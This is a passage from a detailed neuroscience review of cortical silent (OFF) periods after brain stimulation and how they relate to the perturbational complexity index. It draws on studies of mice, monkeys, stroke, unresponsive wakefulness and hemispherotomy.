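The silence after a deep pulse was long enough to count as an OFF period. Yet PCIst in awake mice averaged 52.7 with deep pulses and 35.6 with superficial ones, compared with 16.5 under isoflurane for both kinds together. The silence was mostly local, though. In other cortical areas on the same side, deep pulses reduced the firing of only about 10% of neurons on average, so most of the cortex stayed active while the stimulated area was silent.

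### Running and isoflurane

Claar and colleagues separated the waking trials by whether the mouse was running, then repeated the pulses under isoflurane.

| | Quiet wakefulness | Running | Isoflurane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortical firing before the pulse (spikes per second) | 3.5 | 5.2 | 1.1 |
| Thalamic firing before the pulse (spikes per second) | 9.0 | 16.4 | 0.8 |
| Start of thalamic rebound | 156 ms | 123 ms | No consistent time |
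| Start of cortical rebound | 187 ms | 164 ms | No consistent time |
| Median probability of a thalamic burst | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Size of the averaged EEG response (normalized) | 6.1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| PCIst | 55.2 | 39.9 | 14.0 |

The PCIst scores come from the eight mice that ran often enough. The researchers used equal numbers of trials in each state because averaging more trials raises the waking score.

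The paper's abstract describes the silence as reduced during running and absent under isoflurane. In their reply to a reviewer, however, Claar and colleagues report that pulses under isoflurane still evoked a brief local burst followed by roughly 200 milliseconds of quiet. The neurons fired only about once a second before the pulse, so a pause hardly changes their average rate and a statistical test can easily miss it. Isoflurane did clearly remove the rebound at a consistent time.

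The same reviewer suspected that the EEG analysis had hidden a slow wave under isoflurane. The researchers had subtracted the average of all channels from each one, which removes any signal the channels share. They replied that their measures of the response's size and duration don't depend on this step, and that neurons far from the wires showed no significant change in firing. PCIst does use the individual channels, but a wave common to all of them would have added only a few transitions to the score.

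The running trials show that a complex response doesn't require thalamic bursts. These bursts almost disappeared during running, and the averaged EEG response was as small as under isoflurane, yet the complexity score was nearly three times as high as under isoflurane. Superficial pulses also rarely evoked thalamic bursts but still gave fairly high scores in awake mice. Claar and colleagues suggest that complexity in mice peaks at an intermediate level of arousal. PCIst could also account for part of the drop in complexity during running, because it discounts fluctuations like those already present before the pulse, and a running mouse has more ongoing activity.

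In 13 mice, the researchers continued the pulses after turning off the isoflurane. The average score rose from 14.3 to 32.7 in the first half hour and 36.4 in the second, so tissue damage can't explain most of the drop. The average was still below the 48.0 measured before anesthesia, although the paper describes the rise as a return to earlier levels.

### The proposed loop through the thalamus

Claar and colleagues explain the rebound after a deep pulse like this:

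1. The pulse excites the axons of deep cortical cells, many of which project to the thalamus. Nearby cortical neurons begin to fire after about 4 milliseconds.
2. Thalamic neurons follow about 7 milliseconds later.
3. The cortex falls silent. The thalamic neurons become hyperpolarized, either because they have lost the cortex's excitation or because the reticular nucleus, a layer of inhibitory cells around the thalamus, suppresses them.
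4. Hyperpolarization makes a set of calcium channels ready to open. When they do, calcium flows in and the thalamic neurons fire rapid bursts, starting at about 148 milliseconds.
5. The bursts excite the cortex, which resumes firing at about 184 milliseconds and produces the late EEG wave.

The main evidence is that the cortex fires before the thalamus in the initial response but about 36 milliseconds after it in the rebound. In all 13 mice with suitable recordings, trials with more thalamic bursting also had a larger late wave (average correlation 0.5). Around 180 milliseconds, a strong current entered cells near the border between layers 2/3 and 5 of the motor cortex, as expected if thalamic input were arriving there.

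This evidence doesn't establish that the thalamus causes the cortical rebound. A third area could drive both and reach the thalamus first. A direct test would be to silence the thalamic neurons just after their initial response and check whether the late wave disappears. Silencing only the reticular nucleus would help separate the two possibilities in step 3, which Claar and colleagues could not distinguish with their recordings.

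Another test is to hold the thalamic neurons hyperpolarized for longer, which should delay the cortical rebound. Kim, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Effects of low-frequency burst stimulation of the motor thalamus*, using a simulated network of 600 cortical and 200 thalamic neurons. The rebound normally came about 200 milliseconds after a brief stimulus to the thalamus. When they added an inhibitory current for 500 milliseconds, neither the thalamus nor the cortex rebounded until the current ended. The simulation confirms that the mechanism can work, but the model already contained the necessary channels and connections, so it can't show how much a real cortex relies on them.

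Simone Russo, who co-wrote the 2023 mouse study, later published *Thalamic feedback shapes brain responses evoked by cortical stimulation in mice and humans* (2025), which Kim and colleagues cite among the evidence for thalamic rebound. The human response may depend less on the loop between cortex and thalamus. The two prominent waves in the mouse EEG are not apparent in people stimulated with magnetic pulses. Compared with primates, mice have relatively more deep cells that project out of the cortex and fewer upper-layer cells that connect cortical areas. In the mice, only about 0.5% of neurons in other cortical areas changed their firing in the first 25 milliseconds after stimulation. Claar and colleagues therefore suspect that the later responses in these areas arose from thalamic inputs they share with the stimulated area.

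*Causal Cortical and Thalamic Connections in the Human Brain* reports that electrical pulses to the human thalamus evoked a delayed, oscillating response across both hemispheres. Pulses to the hippocampus and amygdala evoked a similar response, but it came later and stayed mostly on the stimulated side. Because these experiments bypass the path from cortex to thalamus, they don't show that a pulse to the cortex makes the thalamus rebound.

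### A similar sequence after touch

An electrical pulse excites many axons at once, which ordinary input rarely does. In *Cortical dynamics in hand/forelimb S1 and M1 evoked by brief photostimulation*, Piña Novo, Gao and colleagues (2025) used a gentler stimulus in awake mice. They bred the mice so that touch and position sensors in the paw responded to light, then flashed light at the palm for 5 milliseconds. The somatosensory cortex began to fire after about 15 milliseconds and the motor cortex about 10 milliseconds later. Each burst lasted roughly 25 milliseconds. Some neurons then fell almost silent, and activity rebounded in both areas at 275–290 milliseconds.

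So a burst, a silence and a rebound can occur without current passing through the brain. But the silence was much less complete than a typical OFF period. Only 22% of the responsive recordings in the somatosensory cortex and 8% of those in the motor cortex showed significant suppression, although low firing rates before the stimulus may have hidden suppression in others. A second flash 150 milliseconds after the first evoked about half the usual response, and a flash after 250 milliseconds evoked a normal one.

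Inhibition probably helps start this silence. Interneurons that contain the protein parvalbumin inhibit their neighbors quickly and strongly, and they produced three quarters of the spikes in the initial somatosensory response. When Piña Novo and colleagues activated only these interneurons, by shining light on the somatosensory cortex, activity there and in the motor cortex was suppressed and then rebounded. This inhibition could explain both effects without the thalamic loop, but the loop could still be involved, because inhibiting the cortex removes excitation from the thalamus, which might then rebound. The researchers did not record from the thalamus.

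Continued firing of these interneurons probably doesn't maintain the silence, because many of them fell silent too. Claar and colleagues found the same in cells they classified as inhibitory by spike shape. Slow inhibition that outlasts the interneurons' firing, or the loss of excitation from other cells, could prolong the silence.

Recordings from monkeys suggest that a neuron's own fatigue is not the main cause either. Yun, Mishler and colleagues (2023), in *Responses of Cortical Neurons to Intracortical Microstimulation in Awake Primates*, stimulated the motor cortex of three awake macaques. A single pulse evoked spikes within about 10 milliseconds, followed by a silence that usually lasted 5–100 milliseconds and occasionally 200. The silence was no shorter on trials in which the neuron did not fire. Firing activates the potassium currents described earlier, so they should have had much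 less effect on those trials.

The monkeys' neurons also responded reliably to another pulse during the silence, but in slices even strong stimulation just after an up state fails to start a new one. The silence may therefore be easier to interrupt in an awake brain than in a sleeping brain, even if the two look alike in extracellular recordings. If so, input from areas that are still active could restart the silent neurons at a consistent time.

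### Human contacts that kept their timing

The human depth recordings contain a more direct example. In awake patients, Pigorini and colleagues found a silence after a pulse at a few contacts right beside the stimulated site, with a large slow wave and a loss of high-frequency power much like those in sleep. Yet phase-locking at these contacts lasted until about 500 milliseconds, as it did elsewhere in the waking brain.

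Pigorini and colleagues think the local silence was a side effect of the electrical current. They suggest that the rest of the network, which had not fallen silent, sent phase-locked activity back to the stimulated area. The local neurons would then resume firing in time with the pulse even if they had kept no trace of it. In deep sleep, the areas that would send this activity back fall silent too.

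This explanation fits the recordings, but nobody has tested it by blocking the returning signals. Local circuits may contribute as well, as they did in the drug-treated slices. A contact can also pick up voltage from active tissue nearby. Pigorini and colleagues reduced this problem by subtracting the signals of neighboring contacts, but without spike recordings they couldn't confirm that the same cells fell silent and later fired in time with the pulse.

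### Why studies of anesthesia seem to disagree

In the rats described earlier, Arena and colleagues found suppression after a pulse under anesthesia but not in wakefulness. In mice, Claar and colleagues found a clear silence in wakefulness and little sign of one under isoflurane. Their methods of measuring silence probably explain much of this difference. Arena and colleagues measured fast activity through screws in the skull, which combine signals from a large area, whereas Claar and colleagues recorded spikes within half a millimeter of the stimulating wires. Skull electrodes could easily miss a silence confined to that small region. The rat results show that suppression was not widespread in wakefulness, and the mouse results are consistent with this.

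Pulse strength is a less likely explanation. Stronger currents lengthened the silence in the monkeys, but the mice received less charge per pulse than the rats. The strongest mouse pulse carried 20 nanocoulombs in each direction, while the standard rat pulse, 50 microamperes for 1 millisecond, carried 50. Arena and colleagues also doubled their current and still found no suppression in awake rats.

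Pulse strength may matter more in explaining why two studies of isoflurane disagree. Dasilva and colleagues found that pulses evoked widespread activity in mice under this drug, while Claar and colleagues saw only a local response. Claar and colleagues point out that Dasilva's team used pulses of 500 microamperes for 1 millisecond, which carry at least 25 times as much charge as the pulses in their own study. Dasilva's team had also induced anesthesia with ketamine and medetomidine before giving isoflurane, and ketamine can increase firing and evoked responses.

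Isoflurane weakens the calcium currents that produce thalamic bursts, so the missing rebound may be partly specific to this drug. Claar and colleagues cite other work in which pulses did evoke thalamic bursts during NREM sleep and under pentobarbital or a ketamine-xylazine mixture.

The depth of the electrode seems to affect the rebound more than the silence. Both deep and superficial pulses silenced nearby neurons in the awake mice, but usually only deep pulses led to a rebound. Arena and colleagues mostly stimulated the upper layers, where a rebound would have been less likely.

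Some of the "quiet wakefulness" trials could also have taken place during sleep, because Claar and colleagues did not record muscle activity, which helps distinguish the two. They consider this unlikely because they worked during the dark hours, when mice are most active. NREM sleep lowers PCIst in mice, but quiet wakefulness had the highest scores of the three states, so the silence in those trials can't come mainly from sleeping animals.

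### Firing that resumes in time with the pulse

These results suggest a narrower version of the hypothesis, in which silence reduces complexity only when firing no longer resumes at a consistent time after the pulse. The extent of the silence therefore matters. The thalamus or other cortical areas can still restart firing on time if only the stimulated area falls silent, but the timing depends more on chance if most of the areas that received the signal fall silent too.

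The recordings from human contacts support this version better than the mouse data do. Claar and colleagues showed that a slow EEG wave came at a consistent time after the silence in mice, but this is weak evidence because the slow part of the response keeps its timing even in human NREM sleep. The human contacts stayed phase-locked at 8–100 Hz, and the mouse study did not measure phase-locking at higher frequencies.

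A well-timed restart isn't enough to make a response complex, however. Kim and colleagues stimulated the thalamus of rats anesthetized with ketamine and xylazine. Cortical neurons fired together, fell silent and rebounded 200–300 milliseconds after the stimulus. When the researchers repeated the stimulus three or four times a second, so that each arrived during the rebound from the last, the neurons fired together even more strongly. Their activity was well timed but highly synchronized, which would tend to keep a complexity score low. In the awake mice, the restart was less uniform, as neurons outside the stimulated area rebounded in only 6 of the 16 mice that received deep pulses.

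Experimenters could test whether timing matters by using light to prolong the silence in awake mice, by the same amount on every trial or by a random amount. If the hypothesis is right, random delays should reduce complexity more than fixed delays of the same average length. But random delays would lower PCI even if the hypothesis were wrong, because averaging across trials removes activity whose timing varies. So the experimenters would also need to align each trial to the moment firing resumed and check whether the activity that followed still depended on which site they had stimulated.

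## Silent periods after brain injury

Patients with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome (UWS) open their eyes and cycle between sleep and wakefulness, but show no behavioral sign of consciousness. Many still have large areas of active cortex. A magnetic pulse to one of these areas often evokes a strong first response that goes no further, much as it does in deep sleep. If a silent period ends the response in sleep, one might also end it in these patients while they are awake.

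### Evoked silence in unresponsive patients

Rosanova and colleagues tested this idea in *Sleep-like cortical OFF-periods disrupt causality and complexity in the brain*. They compared 16 awake UWS patients with 20 healthy people, eight of whom they also recorded in stage N3 sleep. They used MRI scans to aim the coil at undamaged frontal or parietal cortex. They paused to rouse any patient who became drowsy. The electric field in the cortex was about as strong in patients as in healthy people, and each session had at least 200 pulses.

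Every patient responded with a slow wave and a drop in power above 20 Hz at every site the researchers stimulated. No healthy participant showed this drop while awake. The table gives averages, with phase-locking measured near the coil after parietal stimulation.

| | Healthy, awake | Healthy, asleep | UWS, awake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of high-frequency suppression | None | 127 ms | 103 ms |
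| End of phase-locking | 248 ms | 168 ms | 167 ms |
| PCI(t) stops rising | 272 ms | Not measured | 197 ms |
| Range of PCI scores | 0.32–0.64 | Not measured | 0.13–0.30 |

Frontal stimulation gave a similar contrast, with phase-locking ending at 188 milliseconds in patients and 248 in healthy people. The slow wave and the suppression appeared whether or not the EEG just before the pulse contained slow waves. This fits the model by Cattani and colleagues, in which a pulse reveals a tendency to fall silent that may not be visible in spontaneous activity.

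Among the patients, larger slow waves came with deeper suppression (R² = 0.40). The events that the hypothesis links also tended to come early or late together. Phase-locking ended earlier when the suppression peaked earlier (R² = 0.34), and the time when PCI(t) stopped rising correlated with the time of peak suppression (R² = 0.46) and with the end of phase-locking (R² = 0.56).

### Testing the causal claim

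Rosanova and colleagues conclude that the loss of complexity after severe injuries "is due to" this tendency to fall silent, but their data support a weaker claim. They included only patients with PCI scores below 0.31, so the low scores in the table result from how they selected patients. The suppression is still a finding, because they did not select patients for it and a low score can have other causes.

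But the selection left out the most useful comparison group, the minority of UWS patients who have complex responses despite showing no sign of consciousness. The hypothesis predicts that their cortex will not fall silent in the same way. Other patients, mostly with severe damage from lack of oxygen, don't respond to the pulse at all, so silence after an initial activation can't explain their cases.

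The correlations come from 24 recordings, but eight of the 16 patients contributed two each, so the points are not all independent. They relate the times of events to each other, not the depth of the silence to the final score. If some injured brains respond more slowly than others, the suppression, the end of phase-locking and the last rise in PCI(t) could all come later in those brains without one causing another. All three measures come from the same EEG recordings, and the silence is inferred from scalp power because nobody recorded single neurons in these patients.

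The team also recorded one patient three times during recovery from a coma. The first session took place 48 hours after doctors had stopped sedation, when the patient was coming out of the coma and met the criteria for UWS. The second took place when the patient had reached the minimally conscious state, and the third when the patient had emerged from it. Behavior recovered within two weeks. Across the sessions, the high-frequency suppression shrank, phase-locking lasted longer, and PCI rose to the level of healthy, awake people.

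This recovery shows that low complexity after an injury can be reversible. Lost tissue can't explain the first low score, because that tissue did not grow back in two weeks. But many things improve in a brain recovering from a coma, and traces of the sedatives may have affected the first recording. Three sessions in one person aren't enough to tell whether the shorter silent periods allowed complexity to return or a general recovery of arousal caused both.

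Severe brain injury and a slow EEG are not enough to lower PCI below the range that suggests a capacity for consciousness. *Dissociations between spontaneous EEG features and the Perturbational Complexity Index* reports scores within that range for all 40 minimally conscious patients, although many had EEGs dominated by slow delta activity. This is evidence against the possible objection that any severe injury simplifies the response, whether or not the patient is conscious. The study's abstract doesn't report whether these patients had evoked suppression, which would be the more direct test.

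### Silence around a lesion

Simone Sarasso and colleagues looked for the same silent periods in people who were clearly conscious. *Local sleep-like cortical reactivity in the awake brain after focal injury* (2020) describes 30 awake patients with long-standing injuries from strokes, bleeding or trauma. Pulses near the lesion evoked less complex responses, with slow waves and OFF periods. Pulses to the opposite hemisphere evoked complex responses like those of a healthy, awake brain.

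So one brain can produce a sleep-like response and a waking one in the same session, depending on where the pulse lands. This makes drowsiness an unlikely explanation for the silence near the lesion. It also shows that evoked silence can occur in a conscious person, provided it doesn't extend to the whole cortex.

These patients were already injured when the researchers first saw them, so there was no earlier recording for comparison. Russo, Pigorini and colleagues (2021), in *Focal lesions induce large-scale percolation of sleep-like intracerebral activity in awake humans*, recorded the same tissue before and after an injury. Their 21 patients had electrodes in the brain because of epilepsy. As a treatment, surgeons passed a current between neighboring contacts to heat and destroy the tissue where seizures began. Each lesion was an ellipsoid with radii of about 3 and 1.5 millimeters. The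 procedure needs no anesthesia, and the researchers compared roughly 12 minutes of waking activity from before it with a similar period afterwards.

Slow activity below 4 Hz increased most near the lesions and declined with distance. The strongest increases lay within about 29 millimeters, nearly ten times the radius of the lesion. Activity also slowed at some contacts as far as 60 millimeters away. Before making the lesions, the researchers had sent single pulses through the contacts they later used to make them. Beyond 29 millimeters, activity slowed more after the lesion at contacts where those pulses had evoked stronger responses, while distance no longer had a significant effect. The slow activity therefore seems to follow the brain's connections.

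At about 250 contacts, a tenth of the total, slow activity reached the level of the same patients' NREM sleep. Slow waves at these contacts rose from 7.6 to 13.5 per minute, compared with 23.2 in sleep. The researchers had picked the contacts for their increase in slow activity, which accounts for part of this rise. Activity above 60 Hz rose and fell with the waves much as it did in sleep. This is more informative than the rise in their number, and suggests that the waves included OFF periods.

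This is strong evidence that a lesion can cause sleep-like activity in tissue it didn't destroy. Russo and colleagues also checked that the slowing did not vary with the frequency of epileptic discharges. But they recorded only spontaneous activity, soon after the injury, so the study doesn't show how long the change lasted or how the slowed areas would have responded to a pulse.

In *Slow wave generation and propagation in a model of brain lesions*, Gaglioti, Dalla Porta and colleagues (2026) simulated two populations of neurons that excited each other. When they halved the strength of the connections and left adaptation unchanged, steady activity gave way to alternating up and down states. In another test, they strengthened adaptation in only one population, and the other began to alternate too. These results suggest that an undamaged area could develop slow waves because it has lost input,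 or because it is connected to an area that already has them.

### Strokes and the recovery of movement

Studies of stroke can track silent periods over months and compare them with the loss of a specific ability. In *Local Neuronal Sleep after Stroke* (2024), Tscherpel, Mustin and colleagues examined 40 people with a weak arm or hand after a first stroke. They applied magnetic pulses to the motor cortex on the injured side in the first two weeks, and repeated the test in 28 of the patients more than three months later.

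In a quarter of the patients, all with severe weakness, the early pulses evoked a slow wave with high-frequency suppression. Their average PCI was 0.31, and seven scored below the usual cutoff for consciousness, although they were awake and had agreed to take part. Other patients with equally severe weakness but no slow wave recovered better. Among severely affected patients whose muscles did not respond to the pulses, early PCI explained 65% of the variation in recovery. That figure is probably unstable, because the test's degrees of freedom imply only 11 patients.

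The lesions of patients with slow waves had done more damage to connections with the pedunculopontine nucleus, part of the brainstem's activating system, though they were no larger than the other patients' lesions. This fits the idea that cortex falls silent more easily when it loses its supply of neuromodulators. Tscherpel and colleagues also cite a study in which sleep-like responses appeared only at cortical sites where a lesion deeper in the brain had cut the incoming fibers.

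The follow-up results are harder to explain with the proposed causal chain. After three months, the slow waves had disappeared in every patient, and every PCI score was above 0.31. Yet the high-frequency suppression persisted, and phase-locking near the stimulated site lasted no longer than before. If silence and the loss of phase-locking were enough to keep complexity low, the scores should not have recovered.

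One explanation is that PCI covers the whole cortex, while the other two measures came from the four electrodes nearest the coil. The rest of the network may have begun to respond normally while the motor cortex still fell partly silent. The result also fits the earlier calculation that cutting a response short lowers PCI only moderately unless a uniform slow wave fills part of the matrix. Rats under ketamine showed a similar combination of clear suppression and fairly complex responses. (The group with slow waves was small, though, so the researchers could have missed a modest change in suppression or phase-locking.)

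Movement did not improve significantly in this group either, even though the slow waves had disappeared. The motor cortex may respond normally again but still be unable to move the hand if the stroke has destroyed the fibers that carry its signals to the spinal cord.

Sarasso, D'Ambrosio and colleagues (2025), in *Reduction of sleep-like perilesional slow waves and clinical evolution after stroke*, found a closer link between the slow waves and recovery. They tested 12 patients at the beginning and end of a rehabilitation stay of about 12 weeks. The slow waves evoked by pulses near the lesion shrank by about a quarter, from 880 to 667 microvolts. High-frequency power after the pulse changed from a slight decrease to a slight increase, and a local version of PCIst improved. The average score on a standard stroke severity scale fell from 7.2 to 4.3, and patients whose cortical responses changed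 more tended to improve more.

The suppression at the first test averaged only 0.06 decibels, or a little over 1% of power, so the slow wave is the clearer sign of abnormal activity here. Ordinary EEG changed less than the responses to the pulses did, but a specialist blinded to the lesion sites still found focal slowing in all 12 patients at the second test.

The two studies differ on how long the slow waves last. Tscherpel's team no longer found them after three months. In the later study, one of the 12 patients entered almost 18 months after the stroke, and the group still had large slow waves at the end. Different lesions may explain this. In the first study, the strokes overlapped most in deep brain structures, and the pulses often reached structurally intact motor cortex. In the second, the strokes had damaged the cortex itself, and the researchers stimulated within 2 centimeters of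 the edge of the lesion.

### Why a local silence costs a function

An area that falls silent after each strong input can't keep exchanging signals with other areas, so the brain loses some of that area's function. In the motor cortex, this may add to weakness on the opposite side of the body. Tscherpel and colleagues point to similar effects in awake brains without lesions, where brief sleep-like episodes in one region accompany errors in tasks that depend on it.

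A person can be awake and aware while a patch of cortex near a lesion responds as if asleep. Consciousness apparently doesn't depend on any one such patch, as long as enough of the cortex can sustain complex interactions. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* also distinguishes the local slow waves that follow a stroke from the widespread ones in sleep, under anesthesia and in disorders of consciousness.

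It is less clear how much of the cortex has to be affected before consciousness is lost, or whether some areas matter more than others. The evidence that silence is widespread in UWS is also limited, since half of the 16 patients had recordings from only one site. Their responses show that the silence wasn't confined to the edge of a lesion, but they don't show that a pulse anywhere in the cortex would have been followed by silence.

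The seven stroke patients with low scores show a limitation of stimulating only one site. A low PCI from a damaged motor cortex means that activity starting there doesn't develop into a complex pattern, but it doesn't rule out complex activity that starts elsewhere.

### Disconnected hemispheres

In some children with severe epilepsy, surgeons cut all the connections between the diseased hemisphere, or a large part of it, and the rest of the brain. This operation, called hemispherotomy, leaves the disconnected cortex in the skull with its blood supply intact. The isolated cortex receives almost no signals from outside, but the other hemisphere still supports normal wakefulness, so the child can talk, play and describe experiences.

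*Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) compared EEGs from ten such children, all awake, before surgery and 7–35 months afterwards. Surgeons disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of them and the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes of one side in the other three. The researchers measured slow activity between 0.5 and 2 Hz and the spectral exponent, which describes how steeply power falls from low to high frequencies and is more negative when the EEG is slower.

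After surgery, slow activity increased and the exponent became more negative over the isolated cortex in all ten children. Average values there were between those of 44 healthy children in sleep stages N2 and N3, while values in the other hemisphere were close to those of wakefulness. The isolated cortex therefore remained in a state much like deep sleep for months or years, even while the child was awake.

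The comparison is good evidence that disconnection causes the slowing. Each child served as their own control, with the other hemisphere as a second control, and the delay after surgery makes temporary swelling an unlikely cause. The disconnected cortex was already somewhat abnormal before the operation, but the change afterwards was much larger.

The operation cuts the fibers that join the two hemispheres, but only the isolated hemisphere also loses its links with the thalamus and brainstem. Since only that hemisphere slowed significantly, Colombo and colleagues conclude that the slowing is mainly caused by the loss of input from below the cortex. *Integrity of Corpus Callosum Is Essential for the Cross-Hemispheric Propagation* supports this with evidence from split-brain patients, in whom cutting the connections between the hemispheres was not enough to let one sleep without the other.

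The loss of connections between hemispheres may also make a smaller contribution. Slow activity rose in nine of the ten connected hemispheres too, although the average rise was not significant. The operation removes input from both the thalamus and neuromodulators, so it can't separate the effects of losing each. It also leaves most connections between neighboring areas intact within the isolated hemisphere, so it doesn't test the effect of losing them, which may matter more around a stroke.

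The isolated cortex differed from cortex in ordinary sleep. Its slow waves were smaller and longer than those of sleeping children, and it had no sleep spindles, which depend on the thalamus. The main analysis excluded frequencies above 20 Hz to avoid muscle activity, so it could not detect the high-frequency suppression that would indicate OFF periods, and their presence is inferred from the slow waves.

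An isolated hemisphere cannot report whether it has experiences. In *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020) concluded from brain scans that consciousness in the isolated hemisphere was reduced. In a later study of more patients, the researchers found that all the networks usually active at rest had survived, and considered the possibility of an "island of awareness". Colombo's team points out that such networks also persist in deep sleep and under anesthesia, and considers absent or reduced awareness more likely.

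Testing the isolated cortex with a magnetic pulse would be useful, because slow waves in the spontaneous EEG don't always mean a low PCI, as the minimally conscious patients showed. Colombo's team did not try this, but names it as a next step. The hypothesis predicts that the pulse would evoke a slow wave, high-frequency suppression and a low PCI. A complex response would show that cortex can lose all its subcortical input and still not fall silent after a pulse.

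### Attempts to reverse the silence

In 2018, Rosanova and colleagues listed treatments that had improved the behavior of individual patients with severe brain injuries: the drugs zolpidem and amantadine, electrical stimulation deep in the thalamus, focused ultrasound, weak currents through the scalp, and stimulation of the vagus nerve. But they noted that researchers still lacked a reliable way to measure the effects of these treatments on cortical circuits. The improvements therefore don't show whether any of the treatments worked by shortening the silent periods.

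The stroke studies measured the silence, but neither tested a treatment aimed at it. In the 2025 study, patients received the usual program, with an hour of physical therapy six days a week and another hour divided between speech and occupational therapy. There was no untreated group, so rehabilitation may have reduced the slow waves, or they may have faded as the brain healed. Sarasso and colleagues present the silence as a possible target for rehabilitation, and in 2026 Gaglioti and colleagues were still using a model to propose targets for brain stimulation. The slice experiments are much more direct evidence that reducing the silence can restore complexity, but they can't show whether a patient would benefit.

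Removing these slow waves may not always be wise. Krone and Vyazovskiy, in *Unresponsive or just asleep*, ask whether the waves have a function in the cortex around a lesion. Sleep supports changes in the connections between neurons, and Tscherpel and colleagues cite recordings in which slow rhythms accompanied the growth of new axons after a stroke. But their own patients with slow waves recovered poorly, which is evidence against a simple benefit. The team suggests that the inhibition behind the waves may protect tissue at first but hinder recovery if it lasts too long.

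They also cite experiments in which blocking a constant form of inhibition in the tissue around a stroke improved recovery when treatment was delayed. In brain slices, however, blocking the main inhibitory receptors made responses less complex, so such a treatment would probably need a narrow target and a careful dose.

A useful trial would randomly assign patients to treatment and measure the response to pulses at several sites before and after. If the silence contributes to the patients' impairment, it should shorten before or along with clinical improvement, and patients in whom it doesn't shorten should benefit less. The best candidates might be patients whose cortex falls silent after a pulse but rarely does so spontaneously. In Cattani and colleagues' model, a network like this needs only a small reduction in adaptation to respond as it does in wakefulness.

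## What property of the dynamics the index detects

The perturbational complexity index (PCI) usually falls when the cortex goes silent after a pulse, but not always. Awake mice had high scores although the stimulated cortex fell silent for about an eighth of a second, and slices of cortex lost complexity when a drug made their neurons fire in closer synchrony. Researchers have proposed several properties that the index might detect:

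- Freedom from OFF periods. Sanchez-Vives and colleagues treat the length of the silence after a pulse as a sensitive sign of a network's complexity.
- How long a pulse has reproducible effects. Pigorini and colleagues measured this with phase-locking.
- How much those effects differ between areas. In their 2021 review, Sarasso and colleagues argue that complexity measures all look for areas that affect one another (integration) and yet behave differently (differentiation).
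- Excitability. Destexhe and colleagues conclude that irregular, asynchronous firing makes neurons highly responsive, which helps activity spread.
- Nearness to a critical point, a boundary between two kinds of behavior, such as order and disorder. Maschke, O'Byrne and colleagues (2024), in *Critical dynamics in spontaneous EEG predict anesthetic-induced loss of consciousness*, propose this as the explanation for high scores.
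- Effective information. Pigorini and colleagues suggest that cortical bistability reduces this measure of cause and effect.

PCI directly detects variety among reproducible effects during roughly the first 300 milliseconds after stimulation. Averaging across trials removes effects whose timing varies, and the compression step gives a high score only if the remaining effects differ from place to place and from moment to moment. It is less clear what a cortex needs to produce such effects.

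### Effective information in a four-state system

Suppose a system has four possible states, A, B, C and D. An experimenter puts it into each state equally often and records which state comes next. Effective information (EI) is the number of bits that the next state provides about the starting state:

EI = H(next) − H(next, given start)

H is entropy, in bits. The first term measures how varied the outcomes are across all trials. The second measures how uncertain the outcome remains once the starting state is known. Four equally likely outcomes have an entropy of log₂(4) = 2 bits.

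| What happens next | H(next) | H(next, given start) | EI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A→B, B→C, C→D, D→A | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A and B→A, C and D→C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Every state→A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B→A or B at random, C and D→C or D at random | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Every state→any state at random | 2 | 2 | 0 |

EI is lower in the second and third rows because different starting states lead to the same outcome (degeneracy), and in the last two rows because one starting state can lead to different outcomes (indeterminism).

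Pigorini and colleagues think the sleeping cortex shows both degeneracy and indeterminism, ideas they take from a 2013 paper by Hoel and colleagues. It is degenerate because any strong input leads to the same silence, and indeterministic because the input no longer determines when firing restarts. In the four-state system, this would mean that A, B, C and D all lead to silence, which then leads to any of the four at random.

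If every input led to exactly the same silence, the information about which input preceded it would be lost, and even a perfectly regular restart could not recover it. A random restart would also destroy the information about when the input came. In a real cortex, the silence probably varies, because some areas keep firing and others differ in how fatigued they are, so some trace of the input could survive.

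The human depth recordings test indeterminism better than degeneracy. Phase-locking is measured across responses to repeated, identical pulses. Testing degeneracy requires comparing responses to different inputs, but Pigorini and colleagues analyzed only one stimulation site per patient, choosing the one that evoked responses at the most contacts if several were suitable. They did not calculate EI, so the link they draw between sleep and EI is an interpretation of the recordings.

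Destexhe and colleagues describe a study that comes closer to testing degeneracy. Filipchuk and colleagues (2022) played mice 50 sounds and imaged the same neurons in the auditory cortex during wakefulness and anesthesia. In awake mice, different sounds activated different groups of neurons, in patterns that hardly resembled spontaneous activity. Under each of three anesthetics, the evoked patterns closely resembled spontaneous ones and were no longer specific to the sound. Degeneracy would produce this result, though the experiment doesn't show that OFF periods caused it.

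PCI and EI can also disagree in principle, because PCI uses the response to one repeated input. If a pulse to any area of a cortex set off the same elaborate sequence of activity, PCI would be high, but the response would carry no information about which area was stimulated. If a cortex instead had four isolated areas, each responding briefly to its own pulse and to nothing else, the response would identify the stimulated area perfectly, giving 2 bits of EI, but PCI would be low.

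Propofol anesthesia partly resembles the four isolated areas. *Dreaming during anaesthesia*, a scoping review, describes the local response under propofol as a loss of integration and the widespread slow wave under xenon as a loss of differentiation. Because the propofol response is local, a frontal and a parietal pulse would still have different effects, at least briefly. Degeneracy therefore describes the xenon response better, although both responses have low scores.

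### Six routes to a low score

Comparing the ways in which a response can become simple helps separate the proposed properties.

| Cause | Response to the pulse | Why the score is low | Evidence that would point to this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFF periods | Strong at first, then silence and an irregular restart | The slow wave is uniform, and later activity loses its timing | High-frequency suppression and an early end to phase-locking |
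| Too much synchrony | Strong and similar everywhere | Areas do the same thing at once | Similar activity at all sites while phase-locking lasts |
| Too much inhibition | Weak or local | Few areas take part | Wider spread when inhibition is reduced |
| Destroyed tissue | None | There is no pattern to compress | No first response, even to a stronger pulse |
| Seizure | Little change in the ongoing discharge | The pulse adds almost nothing | Seizure activity before the pulse |
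| A pulse that fails to engage the deep layers | A first response with little later activity | The circuits that would prolong the response stay inactive | A higher score with a deeper pulse |

These causes can overlap; for example, too much synchrony tends to deepen the silence that follows. The evidence for them varies. According to Destexhe and colleagues, extra inhibition lowers complexity in the slice model because it stops the effects of the pulse from spreading, but this is less clear in the simulated scores than the effect of reduced inhibition. In the whole-brain model by Sacha and colleagues, longer-lasting inhibition also lowered the score, with much weaker adaptation than in simulated sleep. In awake mice, pulses to the upper layers gave lower scores than pulses to the deep layers, but these were still about twice the scores under isoflurane.

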